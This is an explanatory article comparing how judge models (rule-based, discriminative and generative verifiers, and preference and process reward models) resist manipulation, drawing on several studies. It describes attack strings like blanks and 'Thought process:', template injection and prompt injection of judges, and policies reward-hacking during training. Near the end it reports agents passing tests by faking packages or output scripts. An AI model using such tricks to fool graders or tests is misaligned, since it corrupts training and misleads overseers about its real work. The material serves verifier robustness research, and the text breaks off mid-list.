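# How reward models and verifiers differ in robustness to manipulation

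## What judge models are and what it means to manipulate them

A judge model is a machine-learning model that grades another model's output. Most judge models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. Researchers call using an LLM this way "LLM-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes one or more samples, along with instructions and criteria, and returns an evaluation. The evaluation is an absolute assessment for one sample, a comparison for two, and a ranking for more.

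Developers use judge models to score answers on benchmarks and to train other models. In training, the grade serves as a reward, and the model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce more of whatever earns it. A mistaken grade in training therefore changes how the policy behaves, while one on a benchmark only makes the score inaccurate.

Researchers divide judge models into reward models, which score quality, and verifiers, which decide whether an answer is correct, but they use the terms loosely. For example, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) uses "generative reward models" for judges that compare an answer with a reference and return yes or no, which makes them verifiers.

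### One problem, five judges

An exercise in *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the differences. The task is to give an equation for the line perpendicular to the surface z = x² + y² at the point where x = 4 and y = 1. The reference answer is x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t. The model being tested answered 4 + 8t, 1 + 2t, 17 − t, which is the same line without "x =", "y =" and "z =".

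A **rule-based verifier** is an ordinary program with no learned model. It extracts the final answer from the response, usually by matching text patterns, converts it and the reference answer to a standard form where it can, and returns "correct" if they agree. For programming tasks, the rules are tests that run the submitted code. Programmers write the rules by hand, so the verifier can recognise only the equivalences they thought of. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *xVerify* that tools of this type struggle even to match "one hundred" with "100". In the perpendicular line example, the rule-based verifier rejected the correct answer.

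A **discriminative verifier** is a language model that receives the question, the response and the reference answer and outputs a verdict directly, without written reasoning. xVerify, a model family by Chen and colleagues, reads the whole response, including any intermediate results, and returns "Correct" or "Incorrect". Its training set started with 36,941 answers from various LLMs to benchmark questions. GPT-4o labelled every answer twice, and human annotators checked the harder maths problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. Chen and colleagues then enlarged the set to 43,204 samples, partly by rewriting answers in mathematically equivalent forms. xVerify was therefore trained on many pairs like our two versions of the line.

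A **generative verifier** takes in much the same material but writes out reasoning before its verdict. General-Verifier receives the question, the reference and the short final answer from the response, writes a chain of reasoning, and ends with "true" or "false". It accepted the line. Ma and colleagues built it by fine-tuning (further training) a small mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters on candidate answers and correctness labels from Google's Gemini 2.0. A general-purpose LLM with no training in verification can do the same job if prompted to. Some generative verifiers work without a reference answer. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes one whose developers used reference solutions to produce its training data but did not show them to the verifier, which has to find mistakes in the solution without them.

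A **preference reward model** takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people (or another model) have marked the one they prefer, and it learns to score the preferred answer higher. For the perpendicular line, the model might return 3.1, which means little until it is compared with another answer's score. The input doesn't state which line is right, so a wrong line at the end of a well-presented solution can outscore the right line in a terse one.

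A **process reward model** scores each step of a solution. It receives the question and the steps so far, and developers train it on solutions with a label for each step. Suppose the policy computes the height of the point (17), then the direction of the line (8, 2, −1), and then writes down the equation. If it had written the direction as (8, 2, 1), a good process reward model would lower the score at that step. The effect on the total score depends on how the step scores are combined. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) examines two designs. The Skywork models estimate at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, so the last step's score is used as the total. An earlier mistake then lowers the total only if the last estimate still reflects it. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so the lowest step score is used as the total, and one low score is enough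 to give the whole solution a low score.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on checking answers against references. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe of the Tülu 3 models and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a problem, and the verifier checks each one. Zhao and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a YES from the verifier and 0 for a NO. Ma and colleagues also deduct half a point for a response without a recognisable final answer, and up to half a point from a correct answer whose length differs too much from the reference's.

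Developers use training on human preferences, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, for tasks that have no reference answer, such as writing a helpful reply. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a preference reward model on the comparisons, then train the policy on that model's scores. The human annotators don't score answers during policy training, so the policy is trained on any mistakes in the reward model's scores.

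Many of the experiments on judge robustness use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an extra model, the critic, to estimate how well the policy should do on a prompt. GRPO drops the critic and compares answers with each other. For example, the policy writes eight answers to the line problem, and the judge grades all of them. Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely, with an adjustment for the spread of the grades. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an answer's value under GRPO as entirely relative to the other answers from the same prompt. If all eight answers receive the same grade, the policy learns nothing from them. If seven honest attempts fail and the judge accepts an eighth that consists of a lone "{", only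 the "{" becomes more likely. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Errors in two directions

A false negative is a correct answer that the judge rejects, like the perpendicular line that the rule-based verifier rejected. A false positive is a wrong or empty answer that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong or empty answers that the judge accepts.

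If the errors fall at random, both kinds do similar and fairly mild damage. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, regardless of their other features, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers 0.1. Right answers still score higher, but the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they reviewed that random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

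Errors that depend on a feature of the answer are different, because the policy can learn to produce that feature deliberately, or at least more often. Suppose that a judge reliably accepts the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer. A policy that writes only those words earns full reward on every problem without doing any mathematics. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns reward through flaws in the judge instead of doing the task. False negatives can't be exploited this way, since they can only withhold a reward that the policy deserved. They can still change how the policy answers. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that began answering in Chinese when a checker rejected English, but those policies still had to solve the problem. False positives therefore matter most for manipulation, especially those whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training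 to reinforce it.

The FPR applies only to judges that answer yes or no, and a preference reward model gives a score instead. *HARVE* (2026) therefore tests eight such models by pairing good answers with hacked ones and reporting how often the good answer scores higher, counting ties as failures. Tiwari and colleagues measure how much a process reward model's score changes when they alter a solution. These measures can't be converted into one another, which limits comparisons between kinds of judge.

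### Who or what does the manipulating

Sometimes the manipulator is an outside attacker, a person who wants a particular grade. The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues includes a prompt injection attack, in which the attacker plants text in an answer and the judge follows it as an instruction, selecting the answer the attacker wants. Some attackers can only submit text, while others have a copy of the judge and can calculate which additions raise its score. Tiwari and colleagues use the latter method to establish a worst case.

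Much of the published evidence comes from researchers submitting the same fixed set of strings to every judge, rather than from an attacker of this sort. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, combined 13 types of worthless answer with 471 maths problems. Because nobody tailors the strings to a particular judge, the results are easy to compare, but a low success rate is only weak evidence that a judge is safe, since other strings may still fool it.

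The policy in training manipulates the judge without planning to. It produces an odd answer by chance, the judge accepts it, and training makes the answer more common. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem this way when their policy shrank its responses to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly empty openers such as "Thought process:", and the judge, the large general model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. A flaw that looks trivial can thus make a training run collapse. Some of the attacks in the fixed sets also come from such accidents. Huang and colleagues took two of their 13 types, empty symbols and gibberish, from exploits that a policy had found in one of their own runs.

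### Replacement, append and on-policy tests

In a **replacement test**, the attack string is the entire answer. Every acceptance is therefore a false positive, and scoring needs no further labels. Zhao and colleagues submitted ten strings, including a blank space and "Thought process:", as answers to questions from five benchmarks. On one multi-subject benchmark, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" in 28.9% of cases, Llama-3-70B in 73.0% and OpenAI's o1 in 3.4%. Verifiers with specialised training also differ widely. When a test uses several strings, its ensemble false positive rate is the share of prompts on which at least one string is accepted. Ten strings that each succeed on 5% of prompts can give an ensemble rate from 5% to 50%, depending on how much their successes overlap.

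An **append test** adds the attack string to a wrong answer and measures whether the addition makes the judge accept it. A judge that rejects every response without an answer would pass a replacement test but could still fail this one. An append test also needs a baseline, because a judge may accept some wrong answers even without the string. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study in which realistic appended strings produced false-positive rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges built on Llama models and at most 23% on judges built on Qwen and Gemma models.

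In an **on-policy test**, researchers train a policy against the judge to see whether the policy finds a flaw by itself. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) made the judge the only source of reward, while a rule-based checker hidden from the policy tracked which answers were correct. They recorded an exploit when the share of answers of one worthless type, which the checker marked wrong and the judge accepted, rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next measurement.

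An on-policy test comes closest to the situation developers worry about, but its result depends on the policy as much as on the judge. A pattern has to occur in the policy's output before the judge can reward it. The small policy of Lyu and colleagues almost never produced such patterns on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it briefly to produce them. If a judge passes an on-policy test, it may be robust, or the policy may never have produced an output that exploits the judge's weakness.

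### From one judge to another

Does one judge's resistance to an attack predict another's? A developer who has read that one verifier accepts none of the known attack strings would want to know whether a different verifier of similar size and purpose needs its own test.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge model resists manipulation. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a generative verifier and made it more accurate on a set of difficult cases. Its precision (the share of its acceptances that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. In training, a policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier, while the original model showed no such problem in the same experiment.

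Whether other judges would also resist depends on why the first one did. If the form of its verdict explains the resistance, other judges that give verdicts in the same form should also resist. If the training data explains it, the resistance would carry over only to judges trained on similar data, and if the base model (the general model that the developers started from) explains it, only to judges built on the same base model or a related one. The first judge may also have just happened to reject the strings on the list, in which case we can conclude nothing about any other judge and not very much about the first.

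## The same verifiers compared under two sets of attacks

A verifier may reject the strings on one list by chance, and testing it on a second list is one way to find out. Two studies that used very different lists have four verifiers in common. Zhao and colleagues used ten trivial strings. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, December 2025; expanded for NeurIPS 2026) used sets of hundreds or thousands of strings from an automated search. The studies broadly agree about two of the four verifiers and contradict each other about the other two.

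Omni-Judge was released alongside a benchmark of olympiad mathematics and is built on Llama-3 8B, a general-purpose model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It fills in a short report with the student's final answer, then TRUE or FALSE, then a justification. General-Verifier is the small generative verifier that accepted the perpendicular line.

The other two, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, answer only YES or NO. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba. Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM themselves by adding examples of worthless answers to the data that another team had used for Multi-sub RM. Li and colleagues refer to Multi-sub RM as Qwen2.5-RLVR, a shortened form of its release name.

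### Ten trivial strings

Zhao and colleagues submitted ten strings in their replacement test. Four were a blank or a punctuation mark, and six were phrases that open a solution, such as "Thought process:". Three of those phrases were in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. The questions came from five datasets: 6,000 from a multi-subject collection, 5,000 from NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions from many fields), 1,319 from GSM8K (school arithmetic), 5,000 from MATH (competition problems for high-school students) and 933 from AIME (a harder competition). Each judge gave one verdict per string per question, or 182,520 in total.

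In the table below, the average weights the ten strings and five datasets equally. The worst figure is the highest rate any one string reached on any one dataset.

| Judge | Average FPR | Worst FPR |
|---|---|---|
| *Specialised verifiers* | | |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| *General-purpose models* | | |
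| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |

Models trained specifically for verification don't always resist these strings better than general models. Omni-Judge did about as badly as GPT-4o and slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size. o1 had a lower average than both Omni-Judge and General-Verifier. Only Multi-sub RM and Master-RM beat every general model in the table.

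The comparison between the two groups isn't quite even, because the general models all received one standard prompt while each specialised verifier received its own. The standard prompt includes an instruction to answer NO if a solution is unclear or incomplete, as do the prompts for Multi-sub RM and Master-RM. The prompts for General-Verifier and Omni-Judge lack it, which may have hurt their results. But the instruction isn't enough by itself, since Llama-3-70B received it and still accepted four out of five worthless answers.

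Two of the ten strings, the blank and "Thought process:", account for more than 90% of General-Verifier's average of 9.7%. General-Verifier accepted a blank on 66.8% of MATH problems and "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems, but it accepted none of the other eight strings more than 8.3% of the time on any dataset. Without the blank and "Thought process:" on the list, it would have looked almost as robust as Multi-sub RM. Its worst figure is more relevant to training than its average, because a policy needs only one string that works.

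Omni-Judge's mistakes are spread more widely across the strings. On MATH, six of the ten strings fooled it between 27.0% and 49.4% of the time, while the three foreign-language strings almost never did.

The ranking of these two verifiers also depends on the questions. Omni-Judge had the higher average on MATH (23.4% against 13.8%), but General-Verifier had the higher average on AIME (14.7% against 3.7%). A developer who tested both on only one dataset could have picked the wrong verifier for the other.

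Nearly all of Multi-sub RM's errors came from NaturalReasoning, where three of the strings each succeeded about 11% of the time. On the other four datasets, no string succeeded more than 0.5% of the time. Master-RM's worst result, 2.9%, was also on NaturalReasoning, and its rates on the other datasets were zero.

The two most robust of the four verifiers were also the most accurate on ordinary answers. On VerifyBench, a public set of human-labeled answers, Multi-sub RM was right 95.0% of the time and Master-RM 94.5%, compared with 80.2% for Omni-Judge and 67.7% for General-Verifier. However, Qwen2.5-72B accepted two thirds of the worthless strings despite scoring 94.3% on the same benchmark.

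Master-RM's near-perfect record calls for some caution, because the team that built it also designed the test. Zhao and colleagues checked that none of the ten strings appeared in its training data, but the worthless answers they added to that data were opening sentences of solutions, similar to six of the ten strings. A test with strings from another source is better evidence of how far the resistance extends.

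### Strings found on other models

Li and colleagues had six general-purpose models each propose text that the model would naturally write where an answer belongs. They kept the proposals that changed the same model's verdict on a wrong answer from no to yes. These include formatting fragments, stock phrases that open solutions, and special markers that chat models use to separate speakers' turns.

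The strings are fairly ordinary text because models proposed them. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower for text that a model can predict more easily. For each question, they took the string with the lowest perplexity, which was between about 1 and 100. An older method, which calculates attacks from the judge's internal gradients, produced strings with perplexities between a million and a hundred million. A policy in training would almost never write such gibberish by chance, but it might well write a stray piece of formatting.

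On the six general-purpose models, the found strings were more effective than the earlier ten. The ensemble FPR, the share of prompts on which at least one string succeeds, exceeded 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, while the earlier ten strings reached mean ensemble rates of 54% to 72%. Gupta and Joshi, like Li and colleagues, call the figures above 90% an upper bound because each string replaced the entire answer, and realistic wrong answers with a string appended succeed less often.

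Li and colleagues then tested the four specialised verifiers with found strings. The table compares their MATH results with those of the first study.

| Verifier | Ten trivial strings: highest rate of any one string | Found strings: ensemble FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 49.4% | 99.4% |
| General-Verifier | 66.8% | 0.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.3% | 10.8% |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.0% | 9.6% |

General-Verifier was the worst of the four in the first study but the best against the found strings, which could fool Omni-Judge on almost every problem. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM remained fairly robust, though their rates were no longer close to zero. Multi-sub RM's average rate was about eleven times Master-RM's in the first study, but the gap almost closed with the found strings, where the extra training examples seem to have lowered Master-RM's rate by about one percentage point.

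A verifier's FPR also depends on which models the strings came from. In a smaller comparison, Li and colleagues tested Omni-Judge on 300 prompts from each of four datasets. With 265 strings found on Llama models, which are related to Omni-Judge, the ensemble FPR averaged 99.1%. With 572 strings found on Qwen and Gemma models, it averaged 30.4%, even though this set was twice as large. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM had FPRs of 4.8% and 3.8% with strings from their own Qwen family, and 1.5% and 1.0% with strings from the other two families. The difference between 1.5% and 1.0% is 18 prompts against 12 out of 1,200, which could easily be chance.

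Most of the strings from other families that fooled Omni-Judge contained a special marker, a speaker label, a verdict word or a word such as "answer" or "solution". When Li and colleagues removed every string of this kind, Omni-Judge's rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The rate for Qwen3-30B, a general model, fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. In this study, Omni-Judge therefore resisted ordinary text well, and its very high rates came from strings that interfere with the structure of the prompt or suggest a verdict.

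The search was much less effective when Li and colleagues ran it on Omni-Judge itself. It produced 526 strings, but 491 of them contained a reference answer to one of the test problems, and accepting a correct answer is not an error. Each of the remaining 35 caused a false positive on exactly one problem. When used to generate likely text, Omni-Judge produced plausible answers, while the general-purpose models produced formatting and chat markers. Li and colleagues conclude that Omni-Judge is more at risk from text a policy might write than from text it would generate itself. An attack built for a particular judge is therefore not always stronger than one developed elsewhere.

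### How an ensemble rate grows

The first column of the table above gives the success rate of a single string, while the second gives an ensemble rate. Adding strings to the set can only raise the ensemble rate or leave it unchanged, because each string is another chance for the attack to succeed.

Li and colleagues show how trying more strings raises the share of prompts on which at least one fools Llama-3.3-70B on MATH. The strongest string in their set succeeded on 32.7% of prompts, and at least one of the ten strongest succeeded on 61.5%. If all ten were as strong as the strongest and their successes were independent, the chance that all would fail on a given prompt would be 0.673^10, or about 0.019, so at least one would succeed on about 98% of prompts.

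| Number of strings | Measured ensemble FPR | Ensemble FPR if equally strong and independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 55.7% | 86.2% |
| 10 | 61.5% | 98.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% | over 99.9% |
| 70 | 71.0% | over 99.9% |

The measured rate is lower mainly because the strongest strings tend to fool the model on the same prompts. A small part of the gap may arise because the second to tenth strings are probably somewhat weaker than the first. But if the strings succeeded independently of one another, the second to tenth would each have to succeed on only about 6% of prompts to bring the total down to 61.5%. That would be surprisingly low for strings picked as the strongest, given that the median string succeeded on 30.3% of prompts across the general-purpose models.

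With all 936 strings, the ensemble rate reaches 99.85%, because some of the weaker strings succeed on prompts that the top 70 miss. A policy that had learned only the strongest string would earn a false reward on about a third of the problems. It would need to match strings to problems to get near the full ensemble rate, which is another reason to treat that rate as an upper bound.

An ensemble rate of 99.4% for Omni-Judge could mean that a few strings work on nearly every problem, or that many strings each work on a small share of problems. The two cases would call for different precautions, because a developer could filter out a few strings but could not realistically filter out a thousand.

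The first study's results can be compared on roughly the same basis. For Multi-sub RM on MATH, the ensemble rate of the ten trivial strings must lie between 0.3%, the rate of the most successful string, and about 1%, the sum of all ten rates. The found strings reached 10.8%, so they exposed weaknesses that the ten had missed. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from better strings and how much from the larger number of attempts.

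### The conflict over the same ten strings

Different attacks can give different success rates, but the two studies' results conflict even on the same attacks. Li and colleagues also ran the first study's ten strings, as a baseline, and found rates near 0% for both Omni-Judge and General-Verifier. These were ensemble rates, so even if the strings succeed on the same items, they should have been at least as high as the best single string's rate. In the first study, that rate ranges from 13.9% to 54.1% for Omni-Judge, depending on the dataset, and from 26.7% to 87.0% for General-Verifier.

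The questions are unlikely to be the reason. The second study used four of the same five datasets, and Li and colleagues set aside 5% of each for training judges. Their smallest test had 887 prompts, which matches the 933 AIME problems minus 5%. In the first study, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the 933. Even if all the removed problems were ones that fooled it, it would have been fooled on more than 86% of the rest.

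The wording of the prompts, as printed in the papers, doesn't explain it either. Both papers give the same instructions for General-Verifier, and the same instructions and worked example for Omni-Judge. But in their separate search on Omni-Judge, Li and colleagues added a heading from the judge's report to the prompt and then looked for TRUE or FALSE. They may have done something similar in the main comparison, in which case the judge received slightly more than the printed prompt.

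The studies differ much more in how they read the verdict. Zhao and colleagues extracted it from the judge's written output. On ordinary answers, they could extract a verdict from all of Omni-Judge's outputs and 99.8% of General-Verifier's. They don't state a limit on output length, but General-Verifier gives its decision at the end of its reasoning, so they must have let it write long enough to reach it.

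Li and colleagues define the verdict by the first token of the reply. Before a model writes a token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Li and colleagues subtract the logit for "yes" from the logit for "no" (or TRUE from FALSE, if the judge answers in those words) and count a negative result as an acceptance. Their listed evaluation settings also limit the output to five tokens.

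This shortcut is sensible for a judge that answers with a single word. Li and colleagues checked it on five general-purpose models with 1,000 prompts, and every reply began with YES or NO. In a further 1,200 trials with attack strings, whenever YES appeared among the first ten tokens, it was the first token. But they report these checks only for general-purpose models. General-Verifier's prompt asks it to reason step by step before its decision, and five tokens are barely enough to start a sentence. Omni-Judge's prompt asks for the student's answer before TRUE or FALSE.

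One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that the output ended before the verdict and missing verdicts counted as rejections. General-Verifier would then score close to 0% regardless of the submission. Some evidence counts against this. In the comparison with 300 prompts per dataset, Omni-Judge accepted 98.5% of correct answers, so the method could register Omni-Judge's acceptances. General-Verifier accepted 99% of correct answers in a later control experiment, but it isn't clear whether that control used the same output limit as the main comparison.

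A second guess, which fits the evidence better, is that reading the verdict at the first token prevents the mistake that the trivial strings cause. If Omni-Judge receives a blank, it still has to write something under the heading for the student's answer. It might copy the correct answer from the prompt and then conclude that the two match. General-Verifier could make a similar mistake during its reasoning. If the study forces or reads a verdict before any of this text exists, the judge cannot fill in the missing answer first.

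General-Verifier does do something like this. When Li and colleagues used it as the reward in training runs, it invented answers in its own reasoning and then approved solutions that contained none. This matches the first study, where a blank was among the attacks that fooled it most often, but is hard to reconcile with the rate near 0% in the second. Zhao and colleagues also found that asking general-purpose models for written reasoning could greatly raise or lower their rates.

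The studies conflict only on the two verifiers that write other text before their verdict, which also fits this explanation. For Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, the first token is the verdict, so both ways of reading the output should give the same result. But two verifiers are not many, and neither study tested the explanation, so the conflict remains unsettled. A simple, direct test would be to submit a blank to General-Verifier on the MATH problems and compare the first-token scores with the decision at the end of the full output.

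Until someone does this, the first study's figures are the safer guide for a developer who uses General-Verifier the way its prompt was designed, with the reasoning written out. The 0.0% could reflect a way of using it that no one would choose in practice.

### A different attack on General-Verifier

Li and colleagues questioned General-Verifier's low rates, which stayed below 4% across the datasets. They had found the strings on general-purpose models, and General-Verifier's prompt has an unusual structure, so the strings might have failed even if other attacks would work. As a control, they tried template injection, in which the answer imitates the headings of the judge's own prompt. It supplies a false reference answer and a matching student answer, in the hope that the judge will compare these two and ignore the real reference.

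They tried ten such strings on 100 MATH problems and 100 GSM8K problems. At least one string succeeded on 32% of the MATH problems, but on only 1% of the GSM8K problems. With a sample of 100, the true MATH rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 42%. One string accounted for 27% of the successes on MATH. Li and colleagues conclude that General-Verifier resists the class of strings they had found elsewhere, and that this is little evidence about its resistance to other classes. They didn't run their search on General-Verifier itself, so no one knows whether strings found that way would do better.

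The control does not resolve the conflict over the ten trivial strings. Unlike template injection, submitting a blank requires no knowledge of the prompt's layout. If the first study is right, General-Verifier accepts the blank on MATH about twice as often as it accepted the most successful of Li and colleagues' ten injections.

### Too few verifiers to find the cause

Li and colleagues caution that four judges are too few to show which feature makes Multi-sub RM and Master-RM more dependable than the other two, because the judges differ in several ways at once. General-Verifier is the smallest of the four and the only one that writes out a full chain of reasoning. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM share a base model, most of their training data, a prompt and a verdict format, any of which could explain their similar results.

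Only those two of the four verifiers can be compared closely, because they differ mainly in Master-RM's extra training examples. Omni-Judge's 99.4% is harder to explain. It is the only one of the four built on Llama, and the strings found on Llama models fooled it most often, which suggests that the base model matters. But it is also the only one that writes a report around its verdict, which may contribute to the high rate. The append test, in which Omni-Judge's rate was again by far the highest of the verifiers included, doesn't separate these two explanations either.

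## How the verdict is produced: rules, a direct label or written reasoning

The four verifiers differ in whether they write anything before the verdict, which could explain some of the differences in their results. Huang and colleagues compared a larger group of verifiers, including rule-based ones, and trained policies against several of them.

### What rules miss

Huang and colleagues first tested three widely used rule-based verifiers for mathematics. They took 1,000 problems from each of four reinforcement learning datasets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer right or wrong. Two people independently labelled 1,000 of the answers and almost always agreed with GPT-4o.

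The table shows recall, the share of correct answers that each verifier accepted. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model.

| Rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

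Precision was about 99% or higher in every case, so an answer that one of these verifiers accepts is almost certainly correct. The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues emphasise matches that of the VERL verifier, which mostly compares strings. The other two can also interpret mathematical notation, and they miss about half as many correct answers.

Some of the rejected answers differ from the reference only in notation. In one problem, the reference was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another, the reference was the symbol for "n choose 4" and the model wrote out the formula.

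Recall also falls as the policy gets stronger. The Hugging Face verifier accepted 92% of correct answers from two DeepSeek reasoning models, and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems, whose answers are harder to match. A policy that improves during training could therefore go unrewarded for a larger share of its correct answers. Recall is much lower outside mathematics. On a collection of questions from physics, finance and other fields, the three verifiers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

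The settings of a rule-based verifier also affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin, who rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and submitted them to four configurations of common maths verifiers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of one library disagreed on about half of the rewrites.

These errors are harmful, but a manipulator can gain little from them. A blank answer or "Thought process:" doesn't match any reference answer, and an appeal to the verifier has no effect because no language model reads it. Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison by Cai and colleagues on 500 MATH problems, in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%, respectively.

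Rules still produce some false positives. Xin found a verifier that accepts answers that are off by one when the reference is 10,000 or more. A policy could hardly exploit this, since its answer would already have to be within one of the correct value. A rule is much easier to exploit when it checks something other than the task. Helff and colleagues, also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, studied logic puzzles in which the policy had to find a general rule, but the program checked only the labels that the rule assigned to the examples. Trained policies learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

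### Adding a model as a second check

A **hybrid verifier** is meant to keep the precision of rules while recovering some of the correct answers they miss. It applies the rules first, and any answer they accept is final. If they reject the answer, a judge model decides.

Huang and colleagues combined the rule-based Hugging Face verifier with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general-purpose model that writes out its reasoning. On DeepScaleR, the rules alone had a recall of 93.5% and the model alone 77.4%, partly because the model overthinks simple cases. Together they reached a recall of 96.8%, with a precision of 98.6%.

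They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that had received no further training, with GRPO on the DeepScaleR problems. Before training, it averaged 41.0 on six maths benchmarks. Training with rules alone raised the average to 55.0, and training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3 but took 25.7% longer. More than a third of the hybrid's advantage came from one small competition benchmark, AIME 2024, where it scored 20.4, compared with 15.3 for rules alone. The averages come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show how stable the gain was.

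The hybrid's high precision on ordinary answers is weak evidence that it resists manipulation. It accepts an answer if either the rules or the judge model accepts it, so the rules add no protection against worthless answers. For example, if the model accepts a lone "{" on 20% of problems, the hybrid does too, because the rules reject the "{" every time and pass it on to the model.

Huang and colleagues replaced the small model with R1-Distill-Verifier, a more accurate verifier they had fine-tuned from it. At each checkpoint, they compared the training reward with GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 problems. The training reward jumped after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's assessment later fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with single symbols or long stretches of gibberish. The policy's best benchmark average was 55.6, barely better than with rules alone.

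The same thing happened on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, another maths collection, the rewards diverged at around step 400, and the best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On the general science questions, they diverged after about 200 steps. The policy scored 35.9 on a science benchmark, down from 36.4 before training, while training with rules alone raised the score to 41.4.

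A hybrid of rules and General-Verifier did better than rules alone on all three datasets (57.0, 60.6 and 45.0), although General-Verifier failed when Li and colleagues used it as the reward. A hybrid can be worth the extra resources, but how well it resists manipulation depends on its judge model.

### Tests that agents can get around

For tasks that involve more than a short answer, the rules are usually tests. An agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, works on a computer until it signals that the task is done, and a program then checks the result. The program contains no language model to fool, but the agent may be able to pass the tests without doing the work.

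Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, checked how often models can pass a task's tests without solving the task. They gave 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and told the models to do exactly that. The models couldn't see the test code. They passed in 4,848 attempts, and an LLM judge classified 3,632 of these as exploits and the rest as genuine solutions. At least one exploit worked on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark of command-line tasks, the figure was 47 of 89.

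The classification depends on a judge model, which could be wrong, but Zeng and colleagues manually checked the first 49 tasks with a confirmed exploit and found no mistakes. The 22% measures how many tasks can be exploited, not how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to. More attempts or stronger models would probably find exploits in other tasks.

One task required a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, and others replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. In another task, an agent had to diagnose hard disks from their status data, but it ignored the data and relied on the file names, which happened to indicate which disks were failing.

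Gupta and Joshi cite a related result from Rajan, who had an attacker search for faulty repairs that would still pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attacker found a passing repair that was already known to be incorrect. Having a model write new tests did not reliably fix this, because 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

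### Repairing the tests

The first stage of Zeng and colleagues' two-stage repair separates the tests from the agent's computer. When the agent finishes, the system copies only the files the task is supposed to produce into a new, isolated environment and runs the tests there. The agent can then no longer edit the tests or replace the programs they use, unless it can hide the change in one of the copied files.

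In the second stage, one model attacks the tests and another repairs them. The attacker may read the tests' code. If it finds an exploit, the repairing model proposes a change to the tests or to the list of copied files. The system accepts the change only if

- a review finds that it doesn't weaken the tests or alter the task,
- known genuine solutions still pass, and
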